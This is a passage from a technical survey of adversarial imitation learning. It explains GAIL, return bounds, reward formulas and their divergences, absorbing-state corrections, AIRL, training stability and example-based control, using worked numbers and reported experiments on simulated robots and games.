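| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.471 | 0.667 | −0.12 | 0.69 |

If the discriminator stayed as it is in the first row, A would always get the higher reward, and the agent would eventually choose A every time. Retraining the discriminator prevents this. At 90% A, the agent has overshot, and the new discriminator gives B the higher reward. The agent settles at 80% A, where D is 1/2 for both actions and their rewards are equal.

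At this equilibrium, D is 1/2 everywhere, so no reusable reward is left. A new agent trained on the final discriminator would get the same reward for every action. Discriminators from earlier in training do score some actions higher than others, but those scores only correct the agent as it was at that point.

Goodfellow and colleagues prove that the generated distribution converges to the real one if the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step and both models can represent any function. Real networks meet neither condition. In their experiments, they took one discriminator step for each generator step because training the discriminator to completion each time would take too much computation.

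### A guarantee that holds for any reward

Matching occupancy measures gives a promise about the return even though nobody has written down the true reward. Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, prove it in a few lines. Let R_max be the largest size that the true reward can have, positive or negative. Since the return is a sum over the normalised occupancy measure,

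|J(π) − J(expert)| ≤ (1/(1 − γ)) · Σ |d_π(s, a) − d_E(s, a)| · |r(s, a)| ≤ (2R_max/(1 − γ)) · TV(d_π, d_E)

TV is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions' probabilities. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The true reward affects the limit only through R_max, so the same limit applies to every reward with the same R_max.

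In the two-action example, the untrained agent's distance from the expert is (0.3 + 0.3)/2 = 0.3. With γ = 0.9 and R_max = 1, the returns can differ by at most 2/0.1 × 0.3 = 6. They differ by 6 if the reward is 1 for A and −1 for B, since the expert's return is (0.8 − 0.2)/0.1 = 6 and the agent's is 0. If both actions have the same reward, the returns are equal.

GAIL minimises a slightly different distance, the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS), which is also zero only when the two distributions are identical. With the best discriminator, GAIL's objective equals −ln 4 plus twice the JS. Xu and colleagues show that the shortfall in return is at most (2√2 · R_max/(1 − γ)) · √JS. In the example, JS is about 0.051, so this limit is 6.4 instead of 6.

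The guarantee also prevents the agent from outperforming the expert, because an agent with exactly the expert's occupancy measure has the same return under every reward, including the true one. If A earns 1 and B loses 1, always choosing A would return 10, but a perfect imitator gets the expert's return of 6. Similarly, an agent that perfectly matched CoastRunners games with the boat circling in the lagoon would be exactly as bad at racing as the player in those games.

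The true reward must also depend only on the state and action that the discriminator receives. If success depends on something nobody recorded, two policies can match on all the recorded data and still have different returns.

A real discriminator is also a network of limited size and may miss a difference that matters. In the extreme case Xu and colleagues give, the discriminator can only output constants, so it cannot distinguish any two policies, however far apart their returns are. Their guarantee for practical discriminators therefore requires that the true reward be a weighted sum of functions the discriminator can represent. A more flexible discriminator meets this condition more easily, but it needs more examples. A very flexible one could memorise 3,300 recorded steps and reject everything else.

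Xu and colleagues found the same trade-off in experiments on simulated robots. They used a gradient penalty, which discourages sharp changes in the discriminator's output between similar inputs. A moderate penalty worked better than no penalty or a strong one.

### Why matching whole runs can beat copying actions

The comparable limit for behaviour cloning grows with 1/(1 − γ)² instead of 1/(1 − γ), because a small disagreement about actions can become a large difference in occupancy. Suppose again that a clone errs 2% of the time in familiar states and never recovers, while the expert never errs. The total variation distance between their occupancy measures is 0.17 at γ = 0.9 and 0.67 at γ = 0.99, where later steps count for more.

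GAIL minimises the occupancy difference directly, so its training objective already includes the compounding of errors. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't make it better in general. The two limits start from different errors, and an occupancy error of 2% is much harder to achieve than an action error of 2%. *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning* (2019) points out that GAIL, unlike behaviour cloning, has to interact with the environment to reduce its error.

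Xu and colleagues compared behaviour cloning with GAIL on three simulated robots, using three expert trajectories per task. As they raised the discount factor γ step by step, lengthening the effective horizon, behaviour cloning fell behind GAIL. The two methods were competitive when there were plenty of demonstrations.

### The original experiments

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL in 2016 on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a humanoid figure run. For each task, they trained an expert with the true reward and recorded some of its trajectories, each with only about 50 state-action pairs. They then trained the imitators on these trajectories without access to the reward. The table gives mean scores for the smallest and largest sets of demonstrations on the six harder tasks.

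| Task | Demonstrations | Expert | Behaviour cloning | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4 | 3,571 | 51 | 3,614 |
| Hopper | 25 | 3,571 | 3,384 | 3,561 |
| HalfCheetah | 4 | 4,463 | −494 | 4,516 |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | 4,463 | 3,719 | 4,840 |
| Walker | 4 | 6,717 | 32 | 4,878 |
| Walker | 25 | 6,717 | 1,599 | 6,832 |
| Ant | 4 | 4,228 | 1,612 | 3,187 |
| Ant | 25 | 4,228 | 3,236 | 4,133 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 9,575 | 1,397 | 10,201 |
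| Humanoid | 240 | 9,575 | 5,660 | 10,362 |
| Reacher | 4 | −4.1 | −11.0 | −67.2 |
| Reacher | 18 | −4.1 | −4.8 | −8.3 |

On four of these tasks, cloning with few demonstrations barely worked, but GAIL came close to the expert or slightly passed it with at least one of the two sets. On Ant, GAIL needed all 25 demonstrations to get close. The methods that match feature averages did badly on Ant. One scored −5,122 from 25 demonstrations, while a policy acting at random scores −70. This supports the argument against restricting the reward to a few features.

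But cloning did better than GAIL on Reacher, in which an arm has to touch a target. With four demonstrations, GAIL did worse than random action, which scores −43. Adding a small entropy term improved GAIL's score to −32, still far behind cloning.

Two details favour GAIL in this comparison. Cloning set aside 30% of the demonstrations to decide when to stop training, which left about 140 state-action pairs to train on when there were four demonstrations. On all the harder tasks except Reacher, the scores seem to come from one trained policy per setting, and cloning's are erratic: on Walker it scored 5,947 with 11 demonstrations but 1,264 with 18. Still, GAIL's lead is so large on most tasks that neither detail is likely to explain it.

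GAIL used far more practice data than demonstration data. On Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker and Ant, it collected 50,000 state-action pairs in each of 500 iterations, or 25 million in all, to imitate as few as 200 demonstrated pairs. Ho and Ermon note that TRPO needed a comparable amount to train the experts from the true reward. GAIL therefore saved the work of writing a reward but little or no trial and error. A plant would have to do all of that trial and error in a simulator.

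### How much data the method needs

Part of this burden comes from retraining the discriminator on fresh behaviour after every policy update. Reusing older trajectories would reduce it, but they record how the agent behaved under earlier policies. In *Provably Efficient Off-Policy Adversarial Imitation Learning with Convergence Guarantees*, Chen, Giammarino and colleagues (2024) work out how much reuse is safe. They treat training as a game of K rounds in which one side changes the reward to widen the gap between expert and agent, and the other changes the policy to narrow it.

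Each side has a regret, which is how much worse it did over all rounds than the best fixed choice in hindsight. The total gap between expert and agent is at most the sum of the two regrets. If both grow more slowly than the number of rounds, K, the average gap per round shrinks to zero. Chen and colleagues prove that this still holds when the reward updates reuse data from the most recent policies, as long as the number of policies reused grows more slowly than √K and each policy update is small. In their analysis, the benefit of more data outweighs the error from using slightly outdated data. The proof assumes unlimited expert data and covers only the average over all rounds, so the last policy could be worse.

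In *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025) ask how many demonstrations and how much practice are necessary. Their algorithm, MB-AIL, also learns a model of the environment. In each round it updates the reward to separate the agent's runs from the expert's, and keeps every environment model that fits the observed transitions nearly as well as the best one. It then picks the policy that scores highest under the most favourable of these models and runs it for one episode. After the last round, it returns a policy chosen at random from all rounds.

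Suppose that the total reward of a run lies between 0 and 1, and that the agent may fall short of the expert by ε. Up to logarithmic factors and smaller terms, MB-AIL then needs about

σ² · log|R| / ε²

demonstrations, where σ² is the variance of the expert's return and log|R| measures how many different rewards the algorithm has to consider. Reducing the permitted shortfall from 10% to 1% takes about 100 times as many demonstrations. If both the expert and the environment are deterministic, the variance is zero and the smaller terms take over, so it takes only about 10 times as many. The length of the run matters only through logarithmic factors.

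The comparable result for behaviour cloning depends on the number of possible policies instead of the number of possible rewards. Adversarial imitation therefore needs fewer demonstrations when the goal is simple but the behaviour that achieves it is complicated. Cloning has the advantage when a deterministic expert acts in a random environment, because it only has to learn the expert's choice in each state, while adversarial imitation has to estimate how often the expert visits each state. Cloning might therefore be better suited to a plant whose operators follow a fixed rulebook while demand fluctuates.

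Practice can't replace demonstrations entirely. Li and colleagues construct a family of problems on which every algorithm needs at least on the order of σ²/ε² demonstrations, however much it practises. MB-AIL comes within a factor of log|R| of this limit. When demonstrations are scarce, the amount of practice it needs is also within logarithmic factors of the minimum. These results assume that the true reward and the true environment are among the candidates the algorithm considers.

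Li and colleagues also tested a neural-network version with 64 demonstrations per task and averaged the results over three training runs. OPT-AIL is a recent adversarial method that doesn't learn a model of the environment.

| Task | Expert | Behaviour cloning | GAIL | OPT-AIL | MB-AIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,609 | 2,857 | 3,212 | 3,439 | 3,451 |
| Walker2d | 4,637 | 2,697 | 3,777 | 4,238 | 4,170 |
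| Humanoid | 5,885 | 343 | 1,614 | 2,014 | 5,816 |

MB-AIL needed about 60,000 practice steps on Hopper, 120,000 on Walker2d and 90,000 on Humanoid, compared with 210,000 to 320,000 for OPT-AIL. GAIL used at least 25 million in 2016, although with different experts and versions of the tasks. On Humanoid, GAIL did far worse in these tests than in its original test, possibly because it had much less practice.

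Another experiment by Li and colleagues, meant to show that rewards are simpler than policies, is less convincing. They shrank each network in turn. Halving the reward network's width barely changed the score on what appears to be Walker2d, but cutting the policy network from 1,024 to 256 units per layer reduced it from 4,170 to 705. Ho and Ermon's Walker policies reached expert level with 100 units per layer, so 256 should be enough to represent a good policy. Something in the training procedure seems more likely to have caused the drop.

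### Training a robot policy from recorded trajectories

The same loop now trains much larger policies. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *TAD* (Trajectory-only Adversarial Distillation), use it to train a model with 7 billion parameters that controls a simulated robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. The arm must pick up an object and put it on a plate. A stronger model of the same design serves as the teacher. Many methods of training one model from another need the teacher's probability for each action the student takes, which a company that sells access to its robot model may not reveal. TAD needs only recordings of the teacher doing the task.

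The recordings yield a fixed set of 12,800 samples, each containing the positions of the arm's eight joints at one moment. A small discriminator learns to tell these samples from the student's joint positions. The student's reward is ln D − ln(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a sample came from the recordings, and the student gets no reward for completing the task. The algorithm adds up the rewards over each attempt, compares the total with those of other attempts at the same task, and makes actions from attempts with above-average totals more probable.

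| Policy | Success at some point | Success at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 26.2% | 20.3% |
| TAD, best run | 76.6% | 58.6% |
| Training with the teacher's action probabilities | 81.6% | 59.4% |
| Teacher | 93.8% | 77.3% |

With 256 test attempts per policy, each rate has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. The 50-point gain is therefore far too large to be chance, but the 5-point deficit against training with the teacher's probabilities could be. TAD also used five times as many student attempts. Zhu and Wang didn't test whether a repeated training run would do as well, and they acknowledge that they didn't compare TAD with behaviour cloning on the same recordings. Cloning might produce much of the same gain with fewer student attempts.

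Their failed attempts show that a discriminator can be accurate without helping the student learn. In an early version, the discriminator received both states and actions and soon distinguished student from teacher with 99.8% accuracy, but the student's success rate stayed at about 25%. Weakening the discriminator to 70–80% accuracy didn't help. A later version used only joint positions and still failed when the student's learning rate was low. With the same discriminator recipe and a learning rate 25 times higher, the success rate reached 68.8%. The runs also differed in length, so the learning rate may not fully explain the improvement.

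The return guarantee also doesn't cover TAD, because its discriminator receives only joint positions and success depends on where the object is. An arm can move through the right positions with nothing in its grip. In one test attempt, the student put the object on the plate, then picked it up and took it away. The teacher's success rate is 16.5 points lower when success is measured at the end of the attempt rather than on reaching the goal, so the student may have learned some of this from the teacher's examples.

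## Converting the discriminator's output into reward

GAIL's −ln(1 − D) is only one way to turn D into a reward. Any formula that rises with D gives more reward to behaviour that resembles the examples. If every run were a single decision, all such formulas would lead to the same policy, because each one rewards all actions equally only when D is the same for all of them. In longer runs, the formula can change what the agent learns. It also affects how much the agent can learn from a discriminator that is too accurate or too weak.

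### The distance behind each formula

The reward formulas are easiest to compare using the log-ratio ℓ = ln D − ln(1 − D), which equals ln(d_E/d_π) for the best discriminator. Most of the formulas correspond to a divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ p · ln(p/q), depends on the order of its arguments. The reverse form, KL(d_π‖d_E), averages over what the agent does, and the forward form, KL(d_E‖d_π), averages over what the expert does. If the reward is ℓ, the agent's average reward is −KL(d_π‖d_E), so raising that reward brings the agent closer to the expert.

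Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025) match the common formulas to their divergences in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*. The table adds a clipped version of ℓ and DAIL, a bounded formula they found by automated search.

| Reward | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ln D | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 | One without a standard name |
| −ln(1 − D), used in GAIL | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 | Jensen–Shannon |
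| ℓ = ln D − ln(1 − D), used in AIRL | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 | Reverse KL |
| −ℓ · exp(ℓ), used in FAIRL | 0.24 | 0 | −19.8 | Forward KL |
| ℓ clipped to between −1 and 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | No standard one |
| ½ · D · (tanh ℓ + 1), used in DAIL | 0.001 | 0.25 | 0.89 | None |

The choice of divergence matters when the agent can't match the examples exactly. Suppose the expert passes an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right the other half. One agent always goes left. Another goes left 45% of the time, right 45% of the time, and straight into the obstacle the remaining 10%. The reverse KL is 0.69 for the agent that always goes left and infinite for the one that sometimes crashes, because the expert never goes straight on. The forward KL is infinite for the agent that always goes left, because it never goes right, and only 0.11 for the one that sometimes crashes. The Jensen–Shannon divergence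 is also lower for the crashing agent, at 0.04 compared with 0.22.

Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019) argue for the reverse KL in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* because many tasks only require imitating one of the expert's ways of doing the job. They show that GAIL and behaviour cloning often interpolate between several. This could matter for the gas runs too, since the best ones may well mix the habits of different operators.

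Unlike the other formulas, FAIRL gives a reward that falls as D rises over most of the range. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019) shows that the agent's expected total reward under this formula is proportional to −KL(d_E‖d_π). But the reward changes with the policy, and an ordinary policy update treats it as fixed. In the earlier example, the expert chooses A 80% of the time and the agent chooses A and B equally often. FAIRL's reward is −0.75 for A and 0.37 for B, so the update moves the agent towards B and away from the expert. Retraining the discriminator then widens the gap between the two rewards. Chirra and colleagues found that FAIRL performed poorly on both of their sets of tasks, which they attribute to its steep, unbounded penalties.

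### Rewards that favour long or short runs

Adding the same constant to every reward makes no difference if all runs have the same length, but it can make a large difference if the agent's actions affect when a run ends. Most implementations give zero reward after a run ends, so an agent whose rewards are always positive loses by finishing, and one whose rewards are always negative gains by finishing as soon as possible.

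*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a task that has two ordinary states and a goal. The expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. A looping agent moves from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. The move from 1 to 2 makes up half of each agent's steps, so D = 1/2 for that move. The final move makes up half of the expert's steps but a quarter of the looping agent's, so D = 2/3. The expert never moves from 2 back to 1, so D = 0 for that move.

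With GAIL's formula, these moves earn 0.69, 1.10 and 0. At γ = 0.99, the returns are

Direct route: 0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 ≈ 1.78

With one loop: 0.69 + 0 + 0.98 × 0.69 + 0.97 × 1.10 ≈ 2.44

The loop yields a higher return because the agent collects the reward for the first move twice. With these rewards, the direct route yields more only if the discount factor γ is below about 0.73. An agent that already imitates the expert perfectly has the same incentive to start looping.

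The formula ln D removes this incentive but creates the opposite one, to end the run early. Suppose a walking robot's run ends when it falls. A perfect imitator gets ln ½ = −0.69 at every step, which at γ = 0.99 adds up to about −69 over a very long run. A robot that falls at once might get −4.6 for one obviously bad step and nothing afterwards, so falling gives a much higher return. The log-ratio ℓ can take either sign, but it is mostly negative early in training, when the discriminator easily recognises the agent. Kostrikov and colleagues report that agents trained on ℓ also commonly end their runs early.

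This bias complicates the evidence for GAIL. Kostrikov and colleagues point out that an algorithm can often succeed on tasks that reward survival with any strictly positive reward, whatever the discriminator has learned. In the standard versions of Hopper and Walker, runs end when the robot falls, so GAIL's positive reward may have contributed to its high scores there. GAIL also matched the expert on HalfCheetah, where runs have a fixed length, so the bias can't account for all of its success.

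Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC) corrects the bias by extending every finished run with an absorbing state, which the agent can never leave. An extra input tells the discriminator whether a state is absorbing, and the discriminator learns a reward for it as for any other state. The return from the last real step T becomes

R_T = r(s_T, a_T) + γ · r(absorbing) + γ² · r(absorbing) + …

Finishing now has a learned value instead of zero. In the three-state task, an expert that finishes early spends more time in the absorbing state than the looping agent does, so D there is slightly above 1/2. Recomputing all the rewards from discounted visits gives about 70.03 for the direct route and 69.05 for the loop, so the direct route is better. Including the absorbing state also restores an assumption behind occupancy matching, that every run has the same total weight.

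DAC also trains its discriminator on stored behaviour from earlier policies, and on average it needs about a tenth as much interaction with the environment. The correction may be unnecessary for the gas data, because every run has 30 steps. It would matter in a simulator that stopped a run whenever the pressure became unsafe, because an agent rewarded with ln D might learn to cause the shutdown.

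### Recovering a reward that can be reused

GAIL leaves no reusable reward once training has succeeded. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced, keeps one by building the policy's own action probabilities into the discriminator:

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s))

Only f is learned, since π is already known. The log-ratio reward is f − ln π(a|s). When the agent matches the expert, D is 1/2, as in GAIL, but here that means f = ln π(a|s). In the example with two actions, f is ln 0.8 ≈ −0.22 for A and ln 0.2 ≈ −1.61 for B, so it is still higher for the action the expert prefers.

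However, a reward like this only works in the environment where the algorithm learned it. Fu and colleagues show that f becomes the advantage of each action, meaning how much better the action is than the policy's usual behaviour in that state. If the expert turns left in a maze because the passage is on the left, the learned reward will be higher for turning left, even after someone moves the passage to the right.

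AIRL therefore splits f into two parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here s′ is the next state. The h terms have the form of potential-based shaping, which doesn't change the best policy in the original environment. They can account for the value of getting closer to the goal, which depends on the layout of the maze, so that g can represent only the goal. Because g depends only on the state, it can't just record the expert's actions.

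Fu and colleagues prove that g equals the true reward up to a constant, and h the value of each state up to a constant, under several conditions:

- The true reward depends only on the state.
- The environment is deterministic.
- The environment's dynamics are decomposable. If one knows only the sum of a function of the current state and a function of the next state, it must be possible to separate the two. Adding the option of staying put in every state is one way to ensure this, provided that the agent can get from any state to any other.
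- The demonstrations come from an optimal policy in the maximum-entropy sense, and training reaches its optimum.

Fu and colleagues also proved that a reward must depend only on the state if it is to give the right policy under every possible set of dynamics, so the restriction on g is necessary in that respect. In their experiments, AIRL recovered the true reward in small artificial problems with 16 states. On robot tasks, it imitated about as well as GAIL but did far better when the environment changed after training.

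Many real rewards depend on actions, though. Qureshi, Yip and Boots (2018), in *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that locomotion rewards normally penalize large actions, and AIRL with a state-only reward can't recover that penalty. They also found that state-only AIRL was significantly worse at plain imitation than GAIL or AIRL with a reward that could depend on actions. Their alternative learns a reward from both states and actions and reportedly transfers well, but it lacks the simple guarantee of the state-only case. A gas plant would probably violate the conditions for that guarantee too, since some valve operations themselves cost money and demand fluctuates. AIRL might still learn a useful reward there, but it may not be the true one.

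### Training that oscillates

GAIL's scores often rise and fall during training instead of settling. The discriminator and the policy keep reacting to each other, and either can overshoot. Luo, Pearce and colleagues (2024), in *C-GAIL*, study this with control theory, which deals with keeping changing systems near a desired state. They describe training by two equations, one for the discriminator and one for the policy:

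dD/dt = ρ_E(s, a)/D − ρ_π(s, a)/(1 − D)

dπ(a|s)/dt = ρ_π(s) · A(s, a)

Here t is training time, ρ_π(s) is the discounted number of visits to state s, and A is the action's advantage when the reward is GAIL's plus a bonus of −λ ln π(a|s) for randomness.

In the desired state, the agent's policy equals the expert's and D = 1/2. The first equation gives zero there, so the discriminator stops changing, but the second is generally nonzero. The discriminator rewards every action equally, so only the bonus favours some actions over others, and it pushes the agent towards actions the expert rarely takes. With λ = 0.1, an agent in the two-action example would end up choosing A about 76% of the time instead of the expert's 80%.

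From this, Luo and colleagues conclude that GAIL can't converge to the expert's policy even with unlimited data. As they acknowledge, this holds only when λ is positive, so it doesn't explain instability in most of Ho and Ermon's experiments, where λ was zero. Even when the desired state is an equilibrium, training may circle it or move away from it.

The proposed remedy adds a controller term to each equation. The discriminator's term is −k(D − 1/2), which pulls D back towards 1/2. The policy's term cancels the push from the randomness bonus. Luo and colleagues prove that training then converges to the desired state, but only if it starts close enough and in a simplified one-step setting. The exact controller also needs the expert's action probabilities, which are unknown in practice, so C-GAIL uses a regularisation term in the training loss instead. When they added this term to DAC on five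 simulated robots, with four demonstrations each, training was faster and oscillated less. A larger k speeds up the discriminator's convergence but may widen the oscillation.

### A discriminator that wins too easily

The discriminator can also become so accurate that every action the agent tries gets nearly the same low score. A constant reward gives the learning algorithm no basis for choosing between actions. In *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)*, Diwan, Urain and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly this can happen in Adversarial Motion Priors (AMP), a method that trains simulated humanoids on motion-capture recordings. They trained a walking policy on 0.5, 2 or 5 million samples, froze it, and retrained the discriminator against it. In all three cases, the discriminator reached 100% accuracy within 75 iterations, and its scores for the agent's movements quickly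 dropped to near zero.

Freezing the policy makes discrimination easier than in normal training, where the policy keeps changing. Diwan and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial methods still work about as well as their alternative, and suggest that these constant changes may keep the discriminator from perfectly distinguishing the policy's behavior from the examples.

Perfect accuracy needn't make the reward useless either, since accuracy only measures whether samples fall on the correct side of the boundary. If an improvement in the agent's walk raises D from 0.0001 to 0.001, GAIL's reward increases by only 0.0009, but ln D and ℓ both increase by 2.3. These larger differences in reward help only if they reflect better behaviour and not noise.

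The reward seems to be quite noisy. In another test, Diwan and colleagues paused policy updates after 2, 5 or 10 million samples and kept training the discriminator. The rewards for the unchanged policy varied widely, though less so when the policy had trained for longer. They explain that the discriminator has learned to distinguish the expert's movements from the agent's current ones, and that its output can be arbitrary for any other movement. When a policy update leads to new movements, the rewards for those movements may therefore be misleading.

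NEAR avoids the contest between agent and discriminator by training a reward network before the agent starts learning. The network learns from the expert's recordings, with 50 different levels of noise added, to score how close any movement is to the expert's. This score is the reward, and at each noise level the scoring stays fixed while the agent trains. Training starts at the highest noise level, which gives useful scores even to clumsy movements, and switches to lower, more precise levels as the agent improves.

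NEAR did not clearly outperform AMP. Average pose error was 0.51 for both methods on walking, and 0.62 for NEAR against 0.65 for AMP on running. With a single recording to imitate, NEAR did worse, with errors of 0.66 against 0.41 on a mummy-style walk and 0.78 against 0.58 on a spinning kick. On most tasks, NEAR came closer than AMP to the smoothness of the expert's movements. A fixed reward removes one source of instability, but learning the full distribution of expert movements takes more data than learning to classify them.

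### A signal too weak to learn from

The opposite failure is a discriminator that hardly distinguishes good behaviour from bad. *KlaskTron-IL* (Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea, 2026) trained GAIL on Klask, a table-top game in which each player moves a magnetic peg to knock a ball into the other's goal. To test what the discriminator had learned, the researchers took recorded expert moves and changed only the distance between peg and ball. The log-ratio fell steadily as the distance grew, so the discriminator always scored a move higher when the peg was closer to the ball. But the log-ratio only ranged from 0.00 to 0.09, so D stayed between 0.50 and 0.52.

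The agent played badly. It mostly drifted towards the centre and waited, and its peg ended up in a goal in about 20% of episodes, compared with 16% for a behaviour-cloned policy. However, it scored slightly more often than the clone when each policy played against itself (0.116 goals per episode versus 0.102).

A small range isn't necessarily a problem, because a learning algorithm can rescale rewards. It becomes one if other parts of the reward are larger. Under GAIL's formula, for example, a step next to the ball would earn 0.74 and a step far from it 0.69. Prolonging the game by one step would then be worth about 15 times as much as spending one step next to the ball instead of far from it.

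Sohm and colleagues warn that the narrow range may not have caused the bad play. The expert moved its peg at no more than 0.2 metres per second, while the agent moved at its limit of 1.0 on 99.65% of steps. The discriminator could have told them apart by speed alone, yet its accuracy was only 55–60%, possibly because Sohm and colleagues had deliberately restrained it, for instance by freezing it whenever its accuracy on the agent's moves exceeded 75%. D stayed near 1/2 even though the agent was far from matching the expert.

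### Searching for a better formula

For years, researchers derived reward formulas by hand and compared them in experiments. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021) benchmarked several formulas, along with ways of regularising the discriminator, across multiple tasks. Chirra and colleagues used that study's regularisation settings and reported similar trends among the established formulas.

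They then automated the search. Starting from the four established formulas in the table, a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, received pairs of formulas with their scores and wrote new ones that combined them. The system trained an agent with each candidate on a simplified version of Space Invaders and used the Wasserstein distance to measure how far the agent's behaviour was from the expert's. The model then combined the best candidates in the next round. Comparing behaviour this way requires only the demonstrations, so the search didn't use the game's score. After 200 candidates and three hours, the best formula was DAIL's, which can also be written as D³/(D² + (1 − D)²).

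On that game, DAIL reduced the distance to the expert by 20% and raised the normalised score by 12.5% compared with GAIL, the best of the established formulas. It also outperformed all of them on two other simplified games that the search hadn't used. On five simulated robots, its mean score was higher than theirs, but its median was slightly below AIRL's.

Chirra and colleagues attribute the improvement to the shape of DAIL's reward function, which is bounded between 0 and 1 and almost zero for behaviour that looks random. At ℓ = −2, DAIL's reward is 0.002, less than 1% of its value at ℓ = 0, while GAIL's is still 18% of its value at ℓ = 0. Most of the agent's behaviour during training fell between ℓ = −1 and 0, where DAIL's reward increases about eightfold and GAIL's only about twofold. DAIL's formula doesn't correspond to a valid divergence, so it has no theoretical guarantee. Its reward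 is also never negative, so it still favours longer runs, which probably helps in games that reward survival. AIRL did poorly on these games, and Chirra and colleagues suspect that its mostly negative rewards led agents to end the games early.

The advantage over GAIL also depends on how the discriminator is regularised. The table gives average scores on the three games, scaled so that 0 is random play and 1 is the expert's level. Weight decay shrinks the network's weights, the entropy bonus discourages confident outputs, and spectral normalisation limits how sharply the output can change.

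| Regularisation | GAIL | DAIL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Weight decay | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Spectral normalisation | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.73 | 0.85 |

The main comparisons used the gradient penalty, which favours DAIL. Without regularisation, GAIL scored 0.85, the same as DAIL with the gradient penalty. GAIL's score ranged from 0.32 to 0.85 depending on the regularisation, so someone who switches formulas without retuning the discriminator may lose more than the new formula gains.

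## Learning from examples of successful end states

In example-based control, the agent gets only examples of the completed task, such as pictures of an open door, and must learn how to reach that state. Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Replacing Rewards with Examples*, point out that people can supply such examples even for tasks they couldn't demonstrate. A person with two hands can arrange a scene that a one-armed robot must learn to produce, or can search the internet for pictures of it. The examples also take little effort to collect. Ablett, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Imitation Without Demonstrations via Value-Penalized Auxiliary Control from Examples*, collected theirs for real-robot tasks in less than a minute.

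### A success classifier as the reward

The simplest method trains a classifier before the agent starts learning, using snapshots of successful end states as positive examples and states that a randomly acting agent visits as negative ones. The classifier's estimate of the probability that a state is a success then serves as the reward for an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm.

The weak point is the choice of negative examples. A random agent reaches only a small part of the possible states, and the training data doesn't constrain the classifier's output on the rest. In one of Eysenbach and colleagues' tasks, a robot arm pushes a puck to a new position, and the success states show the gripper touching the puck. A random agent rarely touches it, so a classifier could give a high score to any state where the gripper touches the puck, even if the puck is in the wrong place. Reinforcement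 learning searches for high scores, so it will find these states if they are easier to reach than the real goal.

*Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (Xu and Denil, 2019) gives examples of this with a related kind of model, trained to predict reward from labelled camera images. In a lifting task, the simulated arm moved its gripper out of the camera's view, and the predicted reward stayed high even after the arm had dropped the object. In a stacking task, the arm hid all the objects from the camera. In a walking task, the figure stood still in a walking pose.

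### Adding the agent's own states as negatives

*Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) introduces VICE, a method that keeps retraining the classifier. VICE uses the same discriminator as AIRL but compares the agent's behaviour with success states instead of whole demonstrations. If the agent finds a state that the discriminator wrongly accepts, that state becomes a negative example in the next round of training, and its score falls.

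VICE also makes the designer decide when success has to happen. Suppose a run has two steps and the chance of success at each is 0.5, independently of the other. The chance of success at every step is 0.25, and the chance of success at least once is 0.75. Fu and colleagues call these objectives the ALL query and the ANY query. ALL suits a task such as keeping a unicycle upright, and it amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning with the logarithm of the success probability as the reward. ANY suits reaching a goal, and its value is

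Q(s, a) = ln[ p + (1 − p) · E(exp V(s′)) ]

Here p is the probability of success now, and exp V(s′) is the probability of success at some later step. In a test with hand-written success probabilities, a simulated runner came within 0.97 of its target on average under ANY and within 2.01 under ALL. Its average distance from the target over the run was about the same under both.

The main experiments compared VICE with the fixed classifier and with a true success signal, which was 1 inside a goal region and 0 elsewhere. The table gives the final distance to the goal under ALL, averaged over five trials.

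| Task | Success examples | Fixed classifier | VICE | True success signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, from images | 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Four-legged "ant" | 500 | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Pushing an object, from images | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

The ant started 3 metres from its goal, so it learned almost nothing from the fixed classifier. Under ANY, it ended 3.93 metres away, farther than it started. VICE beat the true signal on two tasks, probably because the discriminator's score rises gradually as the agent approaches the goal, while the true signal is zero until the agent arrives. But results for the ant varied a lot between trials, so VICE's lead over the true signal there is less certain than its lead over the fixed classifier.

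### When the agent begins to succeed

Labelling all the agent's states as negative is reasonable at first, because almost all of them show failure. Later, some of them show the completed task. If a share q of the agent's states are successes that look just like the examples, the best discriminator gives those successes a score of 1/(1 + q), which falls from 0.91 at q = 0.1 to 0.67 at q = 0.5 and to 0.5 when every state is a success. An ideal discriminator would still work, because it would score successes above failures.

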